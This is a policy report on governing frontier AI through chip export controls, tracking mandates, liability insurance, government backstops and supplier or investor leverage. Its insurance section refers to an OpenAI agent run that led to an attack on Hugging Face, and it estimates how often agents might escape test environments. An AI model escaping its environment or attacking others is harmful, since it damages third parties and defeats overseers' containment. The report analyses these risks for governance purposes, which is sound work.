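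The bill doesn't require the delay method. A July 2025 draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), also allowed on-site audits and regular certifications by American companies that control the chips. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee's version could count existing business practices as security measures and let the Commerce Secretary waive some requirements. The bill also states that it does not require a kill switch, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*. Suppliers would have to tell the government if they had credible information that chips had gone to prohibited users.

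The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman and former chip designer who is one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account. Nvidia hasn't confirmed it and never put the assurance in writing. But Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to argue that no form of tracking is possible.

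The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law has a different objection, that the required mechanisms could create new security weaknesses and that nobody has tested location checks at scale. Any added software that answers outside messages does give attackers another target. The risk seems manageable if the software can only send a simple reply and can't change how the chip works. It seems much greater for a remote shut-off, which the bill doesn't require.

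Supporters can point to the low cost of the delay method, which a September 2026 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found to be the cheapest of the bill's options, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The bill's flexibility may be a bigger problem than its burden, because if the Commerce Department accepts company certifications as sufficient, it will again be relying on the people whose honesty is in question.

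### What suppliers knew about smuggling

The record so far includes cases in which a supplier lacked information and others in which it had enough to ask more questions.

American rules had largely stopped TSMC from making chips for China's Huawei since 2020. In October 2024 TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, found that Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor, contained a die (the piece of silicon that does the computing) made by TSMC. TSMC had made matching dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied doing business with Huawei. TSMC cut off Sophgo and told the authorities. CSIS reports that Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips through front companies.

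TSMC may not have known where the finished dies would go, but it had the complete layout of a large AI chip and had made an earlier Ascend chip for Huawei before the ban. Manufacturers don't normally study a customer's design to find out what it is for, and they have a commercial reason not to. TSMC therefore seems to have lacked a reason to investigate more than the ability. An American rule from January 2025 gives manufacturers a reason by requiring them to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted AI chip, unless a trusted party confirms, for instance, that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

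Resellers are harder for the original supplier to monitor. In November 2025 prosecutors charged a group with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. They alleged that the group had bought the chips through Janford Realtor, a Florida company that sold no property. Anyone running a basic check would have asked why an estate agent needed AI chips. But prosecutors also charged the businessman who allegedly supplied the chips, so by their account the person best placed to ask was part of the alleged scheme. Nvidia was further up the supply chain and could easily have known nothing about the sale.

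The same problem can occur inside a large company. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the defendants set out non-working replica servers for auditors to inspect. Nvidia said it had been unaware of the scheme, but two senators, Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren, disputed this in a letter to the Commerce Secretary. If the charges are true, people at Super Micro knew the chips were going to China and had a strong reason to hide it.

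Nvidia had more warning about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars of its chips. Huang testified that he learned of government investigations into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024". Nvidia tried to inspect shipments, but Megaspeed blocked some of the checks. Huang said Nvidia got the impression that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia's top lawyer put Megaspeed on a no-sale list in June 2025.

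That November, Huang said in an interview that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China, as Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports. His statement is compatible with the blocked inspection, which isn't proof of smuggling, and Huang says Nvidia still hasn't found any. Megaspeed says it complies with export laws. But Nvidia had been suspicious enough to give up a large customer while publicly playing down the problem. Huang also had an undisclosed personal relationship with a Megaspeed executive, which gave him a conflict of interest.

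Under the Chip Security Act, Nvidia might have had to report its suspicions. Stopping sales did nothing about the chips that Megaspeed already had.

A supplier that bears the cost of losing its chips may track them. Alphabet, Google's parent, reportedly tracks the location of its own AI chips to protect against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Nvidia, by contrast, gets paid whether or not a buyer later resells its chips.

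Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved, because successful smuggling leaves few records. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that a Senate sponsor of another chip bill cites at least eight smuggling networks that each handled more than $100 million. Together, that is at least $800 million, which would buy 20,000 chips at $40,000 each, including each chip's share of the server. This supports the lower part of the range but can't rule out the upper part, because it counts only detected networks.

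Nvidia has called the known smuggling "a drop in the ocean" compared with China's existing computing power. 140,000 chips is a small share of the world's AI chips, but it is more than the 100,000 in the earlier example of a frontier training run. The smuggled chips are probably spread among many buyers, though.

### The government's inspectors

The US Bureau of Industry and Security enforces these export rules. In 2024 it had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of $191 million for everything it regulates, including missile parts and machine tools. That budget equalled about 13 hours of Nvidia's sales in the financial year that ended in January 2025. Only part of the Bureau's staff does enforcement, and about a dozen of its export control officers worked abroad. One of them covered most of Southeast Asia and Australia. By comparison, Stein and colleagues counted 1,800 audit staff at the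 US aviation regulator.

A few inspectors could still do useful work by checking a random sample of servers. A data centre with 100,000 chips, eight to a server, has 12,500 servers. Checking each one for a minute would take a single inspector 26 eight-hour days. But if 5% of the servers were missing or fake, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The inspector must choose the sample, because an owner who chose it could leave out the missing or fake servers. The inspector must also verify each server's identity by more than its label, since a replica can carry a convincing one.

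The Bureau's work is growing. According to Martin, its November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The Senate has also passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines resulting from their information. The Act could bring in evidence from inside resellers and server makers at little cost, but the Bureau would have to start investigating every credible tip within 60 days.

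Huang wrote in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that no company can stop smuggling alone. That seems right, given how often chips change hands. But Nvidia has a much larger budget than the Bureau and knows its own products better, so it can collect much of the evidence if the government checks how it does so.

### Choosing customers and judging safety

All these measures concern who gets the chips and where the chips are. Like the remote-access rule, they apply regardless of how careful a frontier developer is.

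Chip suppliers have little expertise in assessing the dangers of AI models. Nvidia's compliance staff can investigate a buyer's owners and delivery address, but they have no particular skill in judging whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Nvidia does write detailed technical requirements for its cloud partners, including requirements for security and monitoring. It could also require developers to pass an outside safety assessment. Someone else would have to set the standard and do the assessment, and Nvidia would have to be willing to enforce the result against a major customer, perhaps one in which it has invested.

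Even then, the penalty would take effect slowly, because the developer's existing chips would keep running. Suppose a developer has 500,000 chips and expects 100,000 more each quarter. If Nvidia refused to deliver and no rival filled the gap, the developer would have about 17% fewer chips than planned after one quarter and 44% fewer after a year. That would be a serious punishment for a company that kept ignoring its obligations.

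Researchers have proposed chips that count their own operations, which could show suppliers whether a training run had passed a legal threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that this technology has no working prototypes yet.

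## How insurers assess and price frontier AI risk

A liability insurer has a financial reason to prevent its customers from harming others because it has to pay for the harm, whereas a chip supplier gets paid however its customers behave. Allen (2026) argues in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that American insurers have used this position for more than a century to regulate industries that changed faster than the law. Fire insurance is a simple example of this.

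| Step | What a fire insurer does | What the step needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assess | Asks what a warehouse is made of and what it contains | Evidence about which features lead to losses |
| Set conditions | Requires sprinklers before cover begins | A standard that someone can check |
| Price | Charges less for brick than for wood | Enough past losses, or a good substitute, to estimate the difference |
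| Inspect | Sends an engineer to test the sprinklers | Access, and staff who understand what they see |
| Refuse | Declines to renew the policy | An owner who needs cover, perhaps because a mortgage lender requires it |

Insurers' refusal to provide coverage can be very effective when others require it. In 2012 the United States greatly reduced Iran's oil exports by cutting off insurance for the tankers, because ports would not admit uninsured ships. No comparable requirement stops a frontier developer from training a model without insurance.

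### Loss data and liability

In October 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, tested generative AI against nine standard criteria for whether private insurers can cover a risk. Allen reports that AI fully met only one and clearly failed three, including the size of the largest possible loss and the gap between what customers and insurers know. Past losses are also a poor guide to price, ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, over a discount that Air Canada's chatbot invented, to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors in a copyright settlement.

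Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, propose basing prices on tests as well as past claims. Suppose tests show that a customer-service agent makes a harmful error in one of every 10,000 conversations. If a business expects 2 million conversations a year and each error costs $500 on average, the expected loss is:

2,000,000 × 1/10,000 × $500 = $100,000 a year

The insurer would then adjust the price for the business's safeguards, its industry and the chance that one fault affects many customers at once. It could also repeat the tests whenever the model changes. Trout and colleagues think this is necessary because the length of tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so claims data quickly goes out of date.

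The method works for errors that are common enough to appear in tests. If testers run an agent 1,000 times and it never escapes from the test environment, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% per run, at 95% confidence. OpenAI used tens of thousands of agents in the run that led to the Hugging Face attack. At a rate of 0.3%, 10,000 agents would produce about 30 escapes.

Insurers also have to worry about what customers don't tell them. Companies with the riskiest systems have the most reason to buy cover (adverse selection), and once covered, a company may take less care (moral hazard). Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026) reports that underwriters, who decide whether and on what terms to cover a customer, now ask for evaluation results and records of bias tests. An insurer may be able to cancel a policy if the customer answered inaccurately.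 Relying on the threat of cancellation costs less than an inspection, but the insurer may discover the inaccurate answer only after the harm has occurred.

The law matters as much as the data, because a liability insurer pays only what its customer legally owes. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid it over the previous 12 months, although OpenAI separately protects customers against some intellectual property claims. Those terms apply to customers, and Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI. Allen reports that Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power after the attack, and that OpenAI had not agreed by early September. If courts rarely hold developers liable for such incidents, an insurer has little to lose and therefore little reason to demand better safeguards.

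### How a policy limit weakens the incentive

Suppose a frontier developer has a 0.5% chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss for which it would be liable. The expected loss is 0.005 × $10 billion, or $50 million a year. But an insurer whose policy pays at most $50 million expects to pay only 0.005 × $50 million, or $250,000. If better safeguards halved the risk, they would reduce the expected loss by $25 million a year and the insurer's expected payout by $125,000.

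The result depends heavily on the policy limit:

| Most the policy pays | Insurer's expected payment per year | Insurer's saving if the risk halves | Share of the total saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $50 million | $250,000 | $125,000 | 0.5% |
| $300 million | $1.5 million | $750,000 | 3% |
| $1 billion | $5 million | $2.5 million | 10% |
| $10 billion | $50 million | $25 million | 100% |

On a policy with a $50 million limit, an audit would save the insurer $125,000. Even the lightest audit that Brundage and colleagues describe costs $300,000 to $600,000, so the insurer would lose money by paying for it. The insurer could require the developer to pay instead, but the developer could then decide to do without the policy. A discount wouldn't persuade the developer to pay, even if the insurer passed on its whole saving, because $125,000 is less than the average salary of one deep-learning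 engineer.

The insurer also has more reason to worry about smaller losses. Suppose the same developer has a 5% chance each year of a separate $20 million claim. The policy covers this in full, so halving the chance saves the insurer $500,000, four times as much as halving the risk of the $10 billion loss. For society, halving the larger risk is worth 50 times as much as halving the smaller one.

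Trout and colleagues think that businesses could buy AI cover worth billions by 2030 if the industry works together on data and standards, though the lead author has an interest in the forecast because he or she works for a company that sells such cover. Even then, many insurers usually share a large policy. If 20 insurers each provided $50 million of a $1 billion policy, halving the risk would still save each only $125,000. Unless they shared the cost of inspections, each would have reason to leave the work to the others.

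### Cover for businesses that use AI

Most AI insurance is for businesses that use AI or build products on someone else's model. Many of their existing policies don't mention AI, so a court may have to decide whether those policies cover AI-related losses. Insurers call this "silent" cover. As of March 2026, it accounted for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents, according to Trout and colleagues.

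Insurers have started to remove this cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, a company that writes standard American policy wording, published three optional exclusions for general liability insurance, which covers injury and damage to other people. The National Law Review describes them:

- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) arising from generative AI
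- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury
- CG 35 08 applies to claims over products and completed work

Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. One from W.R. Berkley bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Allen points out that a company could therefore lose its cover just because a lawyer mentioned AI in a lawsuit.

Insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability across 49 states by mid-2026, according to Hunton's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Allen counts more than 60 insurance groups that have filed AI exclusions, so many of the 2,369 are probably the same forms filed in different states. State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests.

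But insurers may not be using the exclusions they have filed. AIG says it adopts the standard forms automatically, and Hunton describes the rollout so far as limited. Brokers are also resisting. Marsh, the largest broker, told insurers in October 2026 that it would advise clients to leave any insurer that imposed AI exclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Leading cyber insurers now say explicitly that they cover some AI losses. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) warns that this cover can have its own low limit, such as $500,000 within a $5 million policy.

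Exclusions may make a hospital or bank more cautious about using AI, but they don't list the precautions that would restore its cover. They put even less pressure on the company that developed the model. Customers could ask that company to accept more of the liability, but they have only a few frontier developers to choose from, and even large customers often have to accept the developer's terms.

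Insurers are especially worried that one faulty model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $10 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer should expect about ten a year, totaling $100 million, and will almost never see more than 20. If all the customers use one model and fail together, the expected loss is still $100 million, but it comes from a 1% chance of losing $10 billion. *The coverage gap*, published by aicentral, reports that an Aon executive told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company but not a single failure that causes thousands of claims.

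A few insurers sell cover for AI. Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, offers up to $50 million against errors by AI models. The insurer and customer agree in advance on a level of accuracy, and the policy pays if the model falls below it. Testudo launched a product in January 2026 that covers medium and large businesses against lawsuits over their use of generative AI. Armilla offers up to $25 million for problems such as poor performance and invented facts.

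The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which employs Trout, offers up to $50 million in cover. Customers must be certified under AIUC-1, a standard for the safety and reliability of AI agents, and outside evaluators test their agents every quarter. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice software, became a policyholder in February 2026. AIUC's approach is the closest the market has come to the fire insurer's method, because customers must meet a standard and undergo repeated checks to keep their cover.

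AIUC has some reason to make the standard strict, since it will pay more claims if the standard misses common failures, but it also has a reason to keep the standard easy enough to attract customers. AIUC-1 applies to a customer's agents. A certificate for a voice agent does not cover how the developer of the underlying model runs its training or cyber tests, so it would give no warning of an incident like the attack on Hugging Face.

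### Cover for frontier developers

Frontier developers can buy little insurance relative to the claims they face. OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Anthropic's copyright settlement alone was five times that amount, and Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance did not fully pay for it. Testudo's chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, says the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if it existed.

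Anthropic similarly warned in the prospectus for its November 2026 stock market listing that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The National Law Review adds that Anthropic called the market for AI insurance "nascent and evolving" and said it might be unable to get some types of cover. Companies have a legal incentive to list every plausible risk in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with what brokers and insurers say.

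Anthropic could also pay for many losses itself. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The $10 billion loss in the example would use about 8% of that, and a $50 million policy equals about 0.04%. Although Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion for purchases and leases within 12 months, losing a $50 million policy would have little effect on its finances.

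A developer may still want a small policy to reassure investors and regulators. The insurer has usually tested the system before covering it, so the policy suggests that an outsider has examined the risk and put money behind its judgment. But a developer that buys insurance mainly to reassure others has little reason to choose the strictest insurer, because a lenient one could provide a policy that looks much the same to them.

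OpenAI and Anthropic have considered setting up captives, which are insurance companies owned by their only customer. A captive can have tax and accounting benefits and may buy some cover from outside insurers. But if a developer insures itself entirely through a captive, no independent insurer assesses the developer or has money at risk.

Directors' and officers' insurance may give insurers more influence. It protects executives from personal liability in cases such as shareholder lawsuits, and Anthropic now has public shareholders. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested that an insurer could refuse to pay such a claim because of a safety problem that staff had reported internally. Executives would probably take this threat more seriously than a small discount, but it could also lead them to discourage staff from putting problems in writing.

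### Does insurance make customers safer?

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that private insurers can often regulate safety better than governments can. Insurers learn from claims, compete to judge risks accurately and lose money when they get them wrong. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz were much more sceptical in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), arguing that insurers often lack the ability or the incentive to make their customers safer. An insurer that pays for research into a precaution can't easily stop its competitors from using the results, for instance. An insurer that can price a risk accurately can also profit without reducing the risk.

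Some historical evidence suggests that insurers can improve safety. American insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment for fire hazards, and insurers commonly came to require its mark as a condition of cover. Trout and colleagues also credit insurers' inspectors and engineers with helping to halve workplace injury rates between 1926 and 1945. But technology and employers' own practices improved over the same period, so the fall doesn't show how much insurers contributed.

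Cyber insurance is a closer comparison, because the technology changes quickly and insurers can't easily see inside their customers' systems. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* argues that cyber insurers' questionnaires and discounts for good security improved practices across many industries. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a 2025 study that Allen summarises. They found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover rather than on security, asked shallow questions and enforced their requirements inconsistently. Insurers also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped finance more attacks.

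After ransomware claims rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, many insurers began to insist on multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. This shows that insurers can spread a precaution when they have already lost a lot of money and the precaution is easy to describe and check, but it is much weaker evidence that they would act before the first large loss. Researchers also can't measure how cyber insurance affects security just by comparing companies with and without it, because companies that buy it may already take security more seriously.

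An insurer has no equally simple precaution to demand of frontier developers. It could ask whether their agents run in an isolated environment, but OpenAI would presumably have said yes before July 2026. Finding the weakness would have required someone to test the network and the software store that the agents shared.

Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about whether insurers can cover AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, and that a market will develop as one did for cyber risks. Their prediction is compatible with Abraham's earlier scepticism, because an insurance market can grow without making its customers much safer.

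### Mandatory insurance

Some proposals would require frontier developers to buy liability insurance. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for this over letting developers choose and pay their own auditors, because an insurer that misjudges a developer loses its own money.

A mandate would make developers buy insurance. A developer that needed insurance to operate could not ignore an insurer's conditions, and an insurer's threat to refuse cover would be serious. But a mandate would not make insurers offer the cover. If a law required $10 billion of cover and no insurer would sell it, the law would in effect ban frontier development. If it required only $300 million, insurers would capture only 3% of the benefit from halving the risk in the earlier example.

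Requiring developers to buy insurance also doesn't guarantee that insurers will assess the risk carefully. If the chance of a catastrophe is 0.5% a year, an insurer has about a 95% chance of going ten years without a claim. During that time, a lenient insurer could win most of the customers by charging less. Regulators would therefore need to check insurers' assessments and their ability to pay claims, as well as whether developers are insured.

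### A government backstop on the nuclear model

The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 addressed private insurers' unwillingness to cover nuclear power in full. Each plant's owner has to buy a first layer of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors share the next layer. In 2024 the private layer was $500 million per site, and the two layers together came to about $16 billion. The act also limits the industry's liability, and Congress decides what to do about any loss above the limit.

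Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants governments to require AI developers to carry liability insurance, as nuclear plant operators must. Allen objects that reactors are few and easy to find, while businesses in every industry use AI. This is a strong objection to a scheme covering everyone who uses AI, but a much weaker one if the scheme covers only the five to ten companies that develop frontier models, since there are fewer of them than American nuclear plants.

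Trout and colleagues sketch an AI version with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. In the example, halving the risk would save the first-layer insurers a combined $1.25 million a year, enough to pay for a moderate audit. If eight developers shared the other $9.5 billion of the loss equally, each would owe almost $1.2 billion for an accident at any one of them. Halving the risk at one developer would then save each of the other seven about $3 million a year.

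Developers would then have a reason to want their competitors to be safe, but they would be reluctant to let competitors inspect them. American nuclear companies mostly served different regions and had fewer secrets to lose by letting each other's engineers in. AI developers would probably need an independent inspector who reported to the pool but kept each company's secrets from the others.

The backstop would mainly address the shortage of cover for very large losses. It could make moral hazard worse, because neither insurers nor developers would pay for losses above the pool. The government could charge developers for its guarantee, and charge riskier developers more, but it would then need to assess the risks itself. It would also have to define in advance which events the guarantee covers. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers argued for years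 over whether a war exclusion applied to Merck's claim of about $1.4 billion, before settling in January 2024.

No backstop could cover every danger, because after a loss such as human extinction nobody would be left to make a claim. Trout and colleagues think that private insurers could survive a catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions of dollars, but that only governments could provide most of the cover for something like the collapse of critical infrastructure. They also expect insurers to have trouble pricing criminal misuse of AI.

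### The CSIS recommendations

Allen's paper, which the think tank CSIS published in September 2026, makes four recommendations and matches most of them to specific market failures. It mainly aims to help American businesses adopt AI, so some of the recommendations do little for frontier safety.

The first proposal is a national database of AI incidents. Companies could report minor incidents anonymously, with some protection from enforcement, as American pilots do. They would have to report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. This would give insurers the data they lack on how often losses happen and how much they cost. A similar project, which collected malpractice claims against anaesthetists, led to safer practices and a sharp fall in deaths. But doctors give anaesthetics millions of times a year, so there were many cases to learn from. A database of chatbot errors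 would help insurers price those errors, but it would be of little use for pricing a catastrophe that has never happened. Reports of near misses during training could help with that.

The second recommendation is for federal and state officials to agree on how broad AI exclusions should be, and to set a deadline for insurers to say whether each type of policy covers AI. This would fix overly broad exclusions and the uncertainty of silent cover. It would mainly benefit businesses that use AI. Clearer wording would not give an insurer more reason to prevent a $10 billion loss if the policy limit stayed at $50 million.

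The third is a layered backstop like the nuclear one, which Congress would prepare now but put into effect only once better loss data existed. Allen argues that the backstop would cost nothing if private insurers could manage on their own. It would then pay out nothing after a disaster, but a free guarantee could still encourage companies to take more risk beforehand.

The last recommendation is that the government license independent verification organisations, private bodies that would check AI systems against standards, and speed up work on those standards. Of the recommendations, this one is the most likely to give insurers the information they lack about their customers. Fathom, a non-profit that developed this approach, sponsored Allen's research, so his enthusiasm for it should be treated with some caution. To be useful to a frontier developer's insurer, the verifiers would have to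 examine the developer's internal systems as well as its public products.

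## Why suppliers and investors may not use their power

Cloud providers and chip suppliers earn more as frontier developers grow. Several of the largest also own stakes in developers they supply, so a supplier that cut off a reckless customer could lose both its sales to that customer and part of its investment.

### Who supplies and owns the developers

| Supplier | Developer | Ownership | Supply contract |
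| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | 24% at the end of September 2026 | $250 billion of extra cloud services, agreed in October 2025 |
| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.7% after the November 2026 listing, without votes | $110 billion of cloud services |
| Google | Anthropic | 13.7% after the listing, without votes | $111 billion of cloud services |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | Bought shares alongside the listing | $31 billion of cloud services |
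| Nvidia | Anthropic | Bought $10 billion of shares alongside the listing | 1 gigawatt of computing systems at first, announced in November 2025 |
| Nvidia | OpenAI | An investor | At least 10 gigawatts of systems, announced in 2025 |

After OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, Microsoft held a stake of about 27%, worth $135 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $81.3B revenue* (2026). The stake has since shrunk, but Microsoft's business with OpenAI has grown. OpenAI provided $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue between July and September 2026, almost 11% of the total, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), which draws on Microsoft's quarterly filing.

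Amazon's exposure to Anthropic is larger than its shareholding. It also holds notes that it can convert into shares, and would own 23.8% of Anthropic if it converted them all, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Amazon and Google also sell Anthropic's models to their own cloud customers. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025 went through the two companies, which kept about 16 cents of each dollar.

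xAI belongs to SpaceX and trains models in its own data centres, so its most important outside suppliers are chip companies. NVIDIA (2025) named xAI among its partners in building American AI infrastructure. SpaceX also rents computing power to Anthropic, xAI's rival, for a reported $1.25 billion a month, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*.

Nvidia has bought shares in some of its customers and guaranteed some of their obligations. Mint's *Will Nvidia cut AI startup funding after Jensen Huang’s exit?* reports that these guarantees totalled $118 billion by November 2026, including $105 billion for OpenAI's planned data centre in Ohio. If Nvidia refused to sell chips to OpenAI and the project failed as a result, Nvidia might have to pay under its guarantees.

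In September 2026, Nvidia also agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The purchase should close in the first half of 2027, and Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open to other companies' chips and models. Hugging Face, which alerted OpenAI to the July attack, had asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power in compensation. After the sale, Hugging Face will belong to a company with more than $100 billion at stake in a single OpenAI project. Nvidia could still let Hugging Face pursue the claim and publicise future attacks, but it would have a financial reason to resolve both quietly.

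Large supply contracts also make it expensive for a developer to slow down. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft the sums in the table "regardless of actual usage". The purchases and leases it must pay for within a year average about $190 million a day, and a pause in training would save little of that.

### When a refusal makes financial sense

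A supplier that considers only its own finances would withhold service from a developer only if:

expected penalties + reputational loss > lost margin + lost value of its stake

The left side is the cost of continuing to serve the developer, and the right side is the cost of stopping.

- Expected penalties are the chance that a court or regulator punishes the supplier for continuing, multiplied by the likely amount.
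- Reputational loss is the profit that the supplier would lose because other customers or employees object to its decision to continue.
- Lost margin is the profit on sales that the supplier can't replace. It may be small when computing power is scarce, because another customer will rent the same chips.
- The lost value of the stake is the supplier's share of the developer, multiplied by the fall in the developer's value. Losses on loans and guarantees belong here too.

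In a hypothetical case, a supplier with $400 billion in yearly revenue sells $20 billion of computing power a year to a developer worth $1 trillion, and owns 15% of that developer. The developer has skipped a required safety test, and the supplier is considering cutting off its computing power for a year. The numbers below are also illustrative.

| Term | Calculation | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
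| Expected penalties | 2% chance of a $5 billion penalty | $0.1 billion |
| Reputational loss | Assumed | $1 billion |
| Lost margin | Half of $20 billion in sales, at a 40% profit margin | $4 billion |
| Lost value of stake | 15% of a $100 billion fall in the developer's value | $15 billion |

Continuing costs $1.1 billion and stopping costs $19 billion, so the supplier continues. It would continue even without the stake, because the lost margin alone is $4 billion.

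A legal duty to refuse service mainly changes the first term. Suppose the law allowed fines of up to 3% of the supplier's worldwide revenue, the percentage the EU applies to model developers. The largest fine would be $12 billion. If the supplier expected a 90% chance of paying it, continuing service would cost an expected $10.8 billion in penalties and $1 billion in reputational damage. This would be enough to make a supplier with no stake in the developer refuse, but a supplier that owned 15% of the developer would refuse only if the fine exceeded $20 billion.

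The assumed loss on the stake is reasonable. A 10% fall from Anthropic's first-day closing price would cost Amazon more than $18 billion. A supplier with a large stake has the most to lose when its refusal would be most effective. If the developer could easily find another supplier, the loss would be smaller, but the refusal would also do less to stop the developer.

Microsoft's decision to cut off part of the Israeli defence ministry's service is consistent with the inequality, since Microsoft had no stake in the ministry, kept its other contracts there and faced public criticism. The inequality does not account for executives' consciences, so a supplier might still refuse service at a loss. A policy that relies on such refusals would need some evidence that suppliers will refuse a customer as large as OpenAI.

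Amazon and Google could more cheaply stop selling one of Anthropic's models through their marketplaces. They would lose their commission on those sales but could keep supplying computing power. Unlike a compute provider, a marketplace operator also knows exactly which model is involved. But a marketplace ban would not affect a model that Anthropic used only internally.

### What other investors and customers can do

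Shareholders normally influence a company by voting, but Anthropic's founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the vote. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors. Even after the founders' share lapses, shareholders could take back the trust's seats only with 85% of all ordinary voting shares, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO*. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg owns about 14% of the company but casts about 61% of the votes, and all ten shareholder proposals failed in May 2026.

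This doesn't necessarily make Anthropic less safe, because outside shareholders might vote for faster releases. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day of the listing, Amodei promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" and not to give in to business pressure. The founders' votes make it easier for him to keep that promise but also prevent outside shareholders from enforcing it.

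Lenders can negotiate terms that shareholders usually can't, such as regular reports, vetoes over some decisions and early repayment after certain events. A serious safety failure could be one of those events. Anthropic has little need for such a loan today. But its cash and the money from its listing cover only about a quarter of the $895.4 billion it has committed to spend, so lenders could become more important if its revenue growth slowed.

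Investors can also ask for better information. Anthropic's draft prospectus called safety work "resource-intensive" but did not say how much the company spent on it, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Anthropic separately reported that safety work used about 6% of the computing power for its AI research in a sample week in July 2026. Regular, audited reports of that figure would show investors whether the share fell as competition increased, but would not measure the quality of the work.

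Selling a company's existing shares puts less pressure on it than refusing to buy new ones, because another investor pays for the shares and the company loses no cash. A lower share price matters mainly when the company next raises money or pays employees in shares.

Many of Anthropic's large business customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending, according to NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom*. Business customers can also negotiate for indemnities, as Hunton suggests, and could ask for prompt notice of incidents and a recent outside assessment. But no single customer provides more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue, and more than 11,900 pay over $100,000 a year, so customers would have to act in large numbers to have much effect.

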